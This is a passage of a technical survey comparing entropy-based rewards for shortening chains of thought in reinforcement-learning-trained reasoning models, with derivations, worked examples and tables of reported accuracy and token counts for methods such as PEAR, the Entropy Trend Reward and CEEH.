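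The effect on accuracy depended on the model and the problems. With random rewards and clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on past AIME problems fluctuated over 20 epochs with little improvement, while two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved early on. The proposed explanation is that concentrating probability helps when a model already favours right answers and can entrench wrong ones when it doesn't. That would also explain why lower entropy hurts accuracy more on hard tests than on easy ones.

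Their mathematical account of which models benefit from random rewards is less convincing. It is based on how much advantage correct rollouts lose when rewards are random. For a group of G rollouts with n correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which is 3 when 12 of 16 are correct and 4 when eight are. This equals the total advantage, before division by the standard deviation, that an accurate reward would have given the correct rollouts, so random rewards give them no advantage on average. Strong models lose less because they had less advantage to lose. That may explain why their training is steadier, but not why they improve.

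The experiments show that accuracy can rise without entropy falling, but they are weaker evidence that low entropy is harmless. Clipping changes the size and stability of the updates as well as entropy. Without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 as its updates became extremely large. A validation score based on single answers also wouldn't reveal the kind of loss that appears at pass@64.

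The early gain from raising entropy also counts against a simple link between entropy and accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported the gain, and Wang, who set out to explain it, reproduced it exactly. After 60 steps of training on one problem, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 39.8% to a peak of 63.8%. This 24-point gain is close to the 26 points that Gao and colleagues got on the same test by lowering entropy.

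Better formatting is a more likely cause of both gains than more varied sampling at test time. More varied sampling doesn't explain Wang's result, because the trained model did better with greedy decoding than at a temperature of 0.6. Both experiments were short and used models without reasoning training, so they are weak evidence about a long run that starts from a reasoning model.

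## Rewards that lower entropy only at chosen points

If entropy minimisation reduces accuracy because it is applied uniformly, a reward that lowers entropy only in some places should shorten chains of thought with less loss of accuracy. Researchers have chosen those places by the phase of the response, the trend of entropy over the chain, position, and the difficulty of the question. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, changing only where the reward lowers entropy, and compare accuracy at equal length. Most published designs also change how strongly the reward lowers entropy or add a separate reward for brevity, so they only partly test the claim.

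### By phase: the chain but not the answer

Huang and colleagues' Phase Entropy Aware Reward (PEAR) reduces the reward for a correct answer by max(0, H̄_think − α·H̄_answer), where H̄_think and H̄_answer are the mean entropies of the chain of thought and the final answer. The main experiments set α = 1, so the penalty is zero once the chain's mean entropy is no higher than the answer's. If the answer averages 0.10 nats, lowering the chain's mean from 0.30 to 0.10 raises the reward by 0.20. Lowering it further does not change the reward, whereas uniform minimisation would keep rewarding lower entropy.

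A model can also reduce the penalty by writing a less predictable answer. After training, entropy had fallen mostly in the chain and risen slightly in the answer, so the models may have done a little of both. PEAR still weights every token within the chain equally, so training with it can show whether the answer needs protection, but not whether the chain needs its forking tokens.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, correctness only | PEAR |
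|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.4% | 83.1% |

These are averages over four maths tests. The loss of less than one point that Huang and colleagues report is relative to the untrained models. Compared with training for correctness alone, PEAR lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.6 points, mostly on AIME24, and shortened responses by 31% to 54%.

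Other teams have trained models with PEAR to compare it with their own methods, and two of them got very different results. Xiong and colleagues used harder problems than Huang and colleagues, while *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same grade-school problems, batch size and learning rate. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training.

| Team | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
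|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang et al. | 56.7% → 56.7% | 16,800 → 5,700 | 85.4% → 84.0% | 5,800 → 2,700 |
| Xiong et al. | 53.3% → 70.0% | 11,700 → 9,900 | 90.6% → 91.8% | 5,000 → 3,800 |
| Jiang, Wang et al. | 56.7% → 33.3% | 11,700 → 10,100 | 89.8% → 87.4% | 4,800 → 3,600 |

The first and last rows should agree, but PEAR cut length by two-thirds in one experiment and by an eighth in the other. The token limit in the tests can't explain this gap. Huang and colleagues give the limit as 16,384, but it was probably higher, since their untrained model averaged 16,792 tokens on AIME24. One possible cause is that Jiang, Wang and colleagues saved the version of each model with the best validation accuracy, which may have come from early in training.

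The two Qwen3 models together solved 32 of 60 AIME24 problems after correctness-only training and 21 after PEAR, although PEAR shortened their responses by only about 10%. The gap in problems solved is about two standard errors. If the loss is real, penalising entropy can hurt accuracy on hard problems even when it barely shortens responses. But PEAR slightly raised the AIME24 scores of the two DeepSeek models in the same experiment, so the effect may depend on the model.

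### By trend: the Entropy Trend Reward

Xiong and colleagues calculate their reward from the mean entropy of each step in the chain, H₁ to H_T. A running score tracks the changes, starting from S₁ = 0:

Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + (Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ)

The momentum γ is normally 0.9. The entropy term R is the sum of the scores from S₂ to S_T, and it counts only when the answer is right.

The drop at step k counts in full toward S_k, with weight γ toward S_{k+1}, with weight γ² toward S_{k+2}, and so on, so its total weight in R is 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−k). This weight is largest for early drops, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reward encourages the model to settle its beliefs quickly.

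Collecting the terms by entropy level gives a different picture. For a step t between the first and the last, Hₜ appears with a minus sign in the drop at step t and with a plus sign in the drop at step t + 1. The two weights differ by one term, which leaves −γ^(T−t). The last step's entropy appears once, with weight −1. The first step's entropy also appears once, with a positive weight equal to the sum of all the others. Together these give:

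R = Σ γ^(T−t) · (H₁ − Hₜ), for t from 2 to T

For T = 3, the original definition gives S₂ = H₁ − H₂ and S₃ = γ(H₁ − H₂) + H₂ − H₃. Their sum is γ(H₁ − H₂) + (H₁ − H₃), which matches the formula.

The reward therefore penalises entropy most at the end of the chain. With γ = 0.9, a nat of entropy lowers the reward by 1 in the last step, 0.35 ten steps earlier and 0.12 twenty steps earlier. In the first step it raises the reward, by an amount that approaches 10 in a long chain, which gives the model an odd incentive to make that step unpredictable. An early drop in entropy raises the reward more than a late one, mainly because entropy then stays below its starting level until the end. Entropy in the middle of a long chain has almost no effect on the reward, so the model has plenty of room to explore there.

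Suppose a chain has four steps with entropies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 nats. R is 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6, or about +1.12. Reversing the steps gives about −1.12, and a chain with 0.5 nats in every step scores 0. If the steps are equally long, all three chains have the same mean entropy, so uniform minimisation would reward them equally.

An extra step can raise the score without reducing uncertainty further, contrary to another claim by Xiong and colleagues. Their formula multiplies R by γ for each extra step and adds H₁ minus the new step's entropy. A fifth step at 0.2 nats would raise the falling chain's score from 1.12 to 1.61, although entropy has stopped falling, and many more such steps would bring the score close to 6. Padding therefore raises the score here too, provided the chain started uncertain. When later steps are more uncertain than the first, each extra step lowers the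 score. Entropy was roughly flat or rising over the chain before training, which may be why training shortened the chains instead of padding them.

### Momentum, single tokens and the missing gate

At γ = 0, R reduces to H₁ − H_T, the fall in entropy from the first step to the last. A model trained on that reward still averaged about 7,100 tokens, compared with about 3,200 at γ = 0.5. It is unclear from the formula why the change is so large, because at 0.5 the last three steps still carry almost 90% of the weight. Xiong and colleagues say they tested 0.2 but report no result for it. Between 0.5 and 0.99, average length changed little and accuracy did not vary smoothly.

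A variant that treats every token as a step shortened responses to about 1,500 tokens but scored 56.3%, below the untrained model's 58.1%. Xiong and colleagues say that entropy at single tokens mostly reflects word choice rather than doubt about the logic. The momentum coefficient γ may matter just as much. If γ stayed at 0.9, weights would fall to 0.12 within twenty tokens, so the reward would compare the first token with roughly the last sentence. For single-token steps to cover as much text as 50-token steps, γ would have to be about 0.998.

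Xiong and colleagues also removed the reward for correctness. Average accuracy fell to about 49%, and responses on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond shrank to about 700 tokens. Rewarding only a falling entropy trend is evidently no safer than rewarding only low mean entropy.

### The trend reward against PEAR

Xiong and colleagues trained three models with each reward. The table gives average accuracy over their four tests, with average length in brackets.

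| Model | Untrained | PEAR | Entropy Trend Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.1% (8.5k) | 69.8% (5.1k) | 68.0% (2.7k) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% (8.7k) | 77.2% (6.7k) | 77.1% (4.4k) |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% (8.9k) | 74.6% (7.6k) | 79.1% (5.1k) |

PEAR's 1.8-point lead over the trend reward on the 7B model comes from three competition problems. If every question counts equally, both versions answer 579 of 768 correctly, and the one trained with the trend reward writes little more than half as much text.

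The training was less evenly matched than the tests. Both runs stopped after 207 updates, but PEAR had the lower learning rate and may have shortened chains further with more training, since it shortened them much more in the original experiments. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the settings list low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and normally uses a higher rate, only for the trend reward.

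The trend reward also worked on models of other sizes. The 14B model went from 62.5% to 71.7% with less than half the tokens, and the 1.5B model from 33.9% to 43.4%. The untrained 1.5B model got only 6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, so greedy decoding probably inflates these gains, as it does for the 7B model. More reassuringly, after training on maths alone, the 7B model still solved 75% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programs, while its average response fell from about 4,000 tokens to 1,100.

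### Rewarding drops without charging for rises

*ERR+* goes further in protecting uncertain tokens. For a correct answer, Jiang, Wang and colleagues add up the falls in entropy of at least 0.01 nats from one token to the next. They divide the total by the logarithm of the chain's length, multiply by 0.3 and add the result to a base reward of 1, up to a maximum of 1.5.

Since entropy must rise before it can fall again, this reward indirectly encourages rises. A jump of one nat at a forking token is not penalized, and the return to certainty adds almost a full nat to the reward before scaling. To check whether models exploit this, Jiang, Wang and colleagues compared the total rise in entropy with the total fall and found a ratio close to 1. But the two totals can differ only by the gap between the first and last entropies, so the ratio would be close to 1 for any long chain. They also found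 that entropy changed direction fewer times after training, but the responses had become shorter, and the rate stayed at a little over four changes per ten tokens.

In the paper's check, a typical response had entropy falls totaling about 281 nats over roughly 1,600 tokens. The published formula would give it a bonus of about 11, but the bonus is also capped at 0.5. Nearly every right answer would then get the same reward, and this phase would train only for correctness. However, the code may not match the formula. Dividing by the square root of length would also hit the cap, so it should give similar results, but the paper reports very different ones.

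The entropy reward did little of the shortening. The 1.5B model averaged 6,818 tokens before training and 6,625 after the entropy-reward phase. A second phase, which rewards responses for being shorter than others in their group, brought the average down to 5,450. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 68.4%, but that is the best of four runs. The four runs averaged 66.1% accuracy and 5,794 tokens, compared with 64.2% accuracy for training on correctness alone.

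*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures a different kind of entropy. After each step, a fixed judge model computes its uncertainty about the tokens of the known answer. The reward is higher for chains that lower this uncertainty early and at most steps, and it is multiplied by a factor for brevity. The model in training can't raise this reward just by becoming more certain of its own words, and it can write "wait" freely if the judge becomes more certain of the answer. A 1.5B model trained this way had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared, at 64.0%. But because of the brevity factor and the outside judge, the result is weak evidence about the model's own token entropy.

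Bin and colleagues' Cumulative Entropy Regulation also aims for exploration first and certainty later, but its reward amounts to uniform minimisation.

### By position: Adaptive Entropy-Sparing

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the advantages of particular tokens. In each group, they take the length of the shortest correct rollout as a reference, T_ref. In longer correct rollouts, a token gets a lower advantage if it is among the 10% with the highest entropy in its rollout and comes after position T_ref:

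new advantage = A − β · η · ln(t / T_ref)

Here t is the token's position and β is normally 2. The factor η runs from 0 for the shortest overlong correct rollout to 1 for the longest, and is 1 for all of them if they are equally long. All other tokens keep their original advantage, including all tokens in wrong rollouts and every uncertain token up to the reference length.

Suppose the correct rollouts have 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The first sets the reference, and the second is not penalized because its η is 0. In the longest rollout, an uncertain token loses 0.19 at position 2,200 (just past the boundary), 1.39 at position 4,000, and 2.20 at the end. In the 4,000-token rollout, η is a third, so an uncertain last token loses 0.46.

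This method adds the penalty after GRPO normalises the rewards, so a smaller β weakens the pressure to lower entropy. With the uniform reward, the weight λ cancels during normalisation when every answer in a group is right, so changing it has no effect in those groups. Raising β from 1 to 2 shortened the 7B model's responses on four maths tests from about 3,000 tokens to 2,500, without changing average accuracy.

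The penalty is still crude because it discourages whichever word the model wrote at an uncertain point. A "therefore" that ends the checking is penalized as much as a "wait" that prolongs it. The reference is also based on the shortest correct rollout, which may have skipped a useful check and been right by luck. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is least reliable for problems near the limit of the model's ability.

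They tested each model with 16 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. The first two rows cover four maths tests, and the other rows cover two years of the AIME, a law-school admission test and GPQA.

| Model and tests | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 64.9% | 68.7% | 6,467 | 3,048 |
| 7B, maths | 74.1% | 75.2% | 4,712 | 2,510 |
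| 1.5B, harder and other subjects | 27.0% | 29.9% | 14,477 | 6,894 |
| 7B, harder and other subjects | 45.1% | 47.1% | 11,631 | 5,940 |

On AIME24, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 54.9% while its responses shortened by almost half. This is good evidence that a model can write much less on hard problems without losing accuracy. The evidence that the method raises accuracy is weaker, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained only for correctness, and 1,500 updates on competition problems could produce gains of this size without any entropy term.

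To test whether entropy is a good way to choose which tokens to penalise, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues penalised the same number of tokens at random. Accuracy on MATH500 was 88.5%, compared with 91.7% for the full method and 92.7% for the untrained model. But the random version also produced shorter answers, averaging 1,734 tokens compared with 2,103 for the full method, which may explain some of the loss. In the main comparison of methods on the same test, an unrelated method scored 89.1% with 1,552 tokens, and Arora and Zanette's length penalty scored 90.7% with 2,189. Given those two results, choosing by entropy probably improves accuracy by a point or two. It is also unclear from the description whether the random tokens had to come after the reference length.

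The tests of the settings give more direct evidence about uniformity. Penalising the top 40% of tokens instead of the top 10% lowered average accuracy by about one point in both groups of tests and shortened the maths responses by a further 18%. Giving all penalised tokens in a rollout the same weight, regardless of position, left the model with longer responses (2,546 tokens) and lower accuracy on MATH500 (90.0%), so shortening can't explain that loss. No run appears to keep the entropy rule without the reference length, a comparison that would show whether sparing early uncertainty is what protects accuracy.

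### By difficulty: compressing easy questions

Luo, Liu and colleagues based their method, CEEH, on the idea that a model may need its uncertainty on hard questions but not on easy ones. CEEH keeps a running accuracy for each training question and counts the question as hard if its accuracy is below the average for the whole set. The running accuracy rises quickly when the model does better and falls slowly when it does worse, so one unlucky group of answers doesn't get an easy question reclassified as hard.

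CEEH shortens responses with a length penalty and uses entropy only to protect exploration. A right answer of length L earns:

1 − β · (L − L_min) / L_min

L_min is the length, in tokens, of the shortest correct response the model has given to that question so far. With β = 0.1 and an L_min of 2,000, a 5,000-token response gets a reward of 0.85. The penalty applies only when the group's accuracy is above the running accuracy for that question.

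Luo, Liu and colleagues tried two ways of keeping entropy up on hard questions. One adds Cheng and colleagues' bonus for uncertain tokens to the advantages on hard questions only. The other adds the older entropy bonus to the loss, with five times the weight on hard questions. The printed schedule multiplies that weight by cos(πt/T), where t is the current update and T is the total number of updates. The cosine turns negative halfway through training, so from then on the bonus would penalise entropy, most strongly on hard questions. They describe the schedule as annealing and may have meant it to end at zero.

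The table averages six maths tests for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 16 samples per question. All the trained models used the same 5,000 problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 6,600 |
| Arora and Zanette's length penalty | 69.8% | 5,800 |
| CEEH, bonus in the advantage | 71.3% | 4,700 |
| CEEH, bonus in the loss | 71.3% | 4,100 |

Both versions of CEEH were more accurate than the length penalty, and their responses were 19% to 28% shorter. At pass@16, both versions solved only one more AIME24 problem than the length penalty, and the version with the bonus in the loss solved only two more on AIME 2025. CEEH also changes the length penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the entropy bonus contributes. A run with the new penalty and no bonus would separate their effects, and a run with the same bonus on every question would test whether tying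 the bonus to difficulty matters.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Thinker*, use entropy in both directions. Their Conditional Entropy Shaping picks the most uncertain tokens in each rollout and changes their advantages:

new advantage = A − 0.4·H if the answer is right

new advantage = A + 0.4·H if the answer is wrong

H is the token's entropy in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The method selects 1% × a of the tokens in a right answer and 1% × (1 − a) of those in a wrong one, where a is the group's accuracy. In a right answer of 5,000 tokens, it penalises 50 tokens if every rollout in the group was right, but only 12 if one in four was. A rare success on a hard question therefore keeps most of its uncertain tokens at full value.

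Training used DAPO, 2,500 problems and four rollouts per problem. Over 12 maths tests, the 7B model scored as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 2,583 |
| DAPO | 69.6% | 2,376 |
| DAPO with Cheng and colleagues' bonus | 69.3% | 2,256 |
| Conditional Entropy Shaping | 72.1% | 1,965 |
| Without weighting by group accuracy | 69.5% | 2,462 |
| With entropy as a fixed number | 69.4% | 2,539 |

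The run without weighting is one of the closest tests of selectivity in this literature. It penalises the same share of tokens in every right answer, however hard the question, and the whole gain in accuracy disappears. But it also adjusts more tokens in total, which may itself do harm. When Wei, Sun and colleagues raised the base share from 1% to 5% in a separate experiment, with a stronger adjustment, accuracy on five of the tests fell from 74.2% to 70.7%.

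Conditional Entropy Shaping normally differentiates the entropy term, so each update directly lowers entropy at the chosen tokens in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The last row shows the method with entropy treated as a fixed number. This removes the direct effect, and the method then does no better than DAPO. It therefore seems to work mainly as a loss, unlike the uniform reward and PEAR.

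There are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Accuracy during training stayed flat and was similar with and without the method, so the improvement appeared only in the tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues also turned off DAPO's filter for groups with all-right or all-wrong answers when training with their method, but apparently left it on for the baseline. The gain was also uneven, and accuracy on one test, Minerva Math, was 5.8 points lower than with DAPO. On the 1.5B model, average accuracy rose by 3.7 points and response length fell by 8%.

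Chen, Guo and colleagues set a target number of high-entropy tokens based on the question's difficulty. On easy questions, their reward discourages exceeding the target when the answer is right. On hard questions, it encourages exceeding the target whether the answer is right or wrong. Their models reason about images as well as text, so their scores aren't comparable with the others here.

### Which comparisons are fair

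Five teams tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME24, so most of the designs can be compared side by side. The figures show results before and after training.

| Design | Decoding | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy Trend Reward | Greedy | 43.3% → 56.7% | 11.8k → 4.6k | 85.0% → 90.6% | 4.2k → 1.5k |
| PEAR, trained by Xiong et al. | Greedy | 43.3% → 60.0% | 11.8k → 8.5k | 85.0% → 90.2% | 4.2k → 2.5k |
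| PEAR, trained by Jiang, Wang et al. | Sampled at 0.6 | 50.0% → 53.3% | 10.2k → 9.9k | 92.2% → 91.6% | 4.1k → 3.2k |
| ERR+ | Sampled at 0.6 | 50.0% → 60.0% | 10.2k → 9.8k | 92.2% → 92.8% | 4.1k → 3.3k |
| Adaptive Entropy-Sparing | 16 samples at 0.6 | 53.1% → 54.9% | 13.1k → 7.1k | 92.7% → 91.7% | 3.9k → 2.1k |
| CEEH, bonus in the loss | 16 samples at 0.6 | 50.6% → 53.8% | 10.4k → 6.8k | 91.3% → 92.1% | 3.7k → 2.2k |
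| Conditional Entropy Shaping | 4 samples at 0.4 | 43.3% → 49.2% | 8.2k → 6.7k | – | – |

The two largest gains on AIME24 are both over the greedy baseline. The trained models' scores vary less than the gains, so ranking the designs by improvement would mostly reflect differences in their baselines. Even the final scores aren't directly comparable, since the token limits, prompts and graders may differ. The low starting length for Conditional Entropy Shaping suggests that its tests used a tighter token limit or that their repetition penalty shortened the output.

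Comparisons within one team's experiments are more reliable than comparisons across teams. Adaptive Entropy-Sparing and CEEH have the most reliable test scores, because averaging 16 samples per question removes much of the random variation from decoding. Both selective methods kept accuracy on AIME24 while cutting length by a third or more. But neither team trained a model with uniform entropy minimisation, so their results don't show that a uniform method would have done worse.

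Only Xiong and colleagues compared a uniform reward with a selective one using the same model, training problems and tests, and the two trained models gave responses of about the same length. This is therefore the fairest comparison of the two ideas, and the selective reward did better. It is also among the least precise, because each model was scored on a single greedy answer per question.
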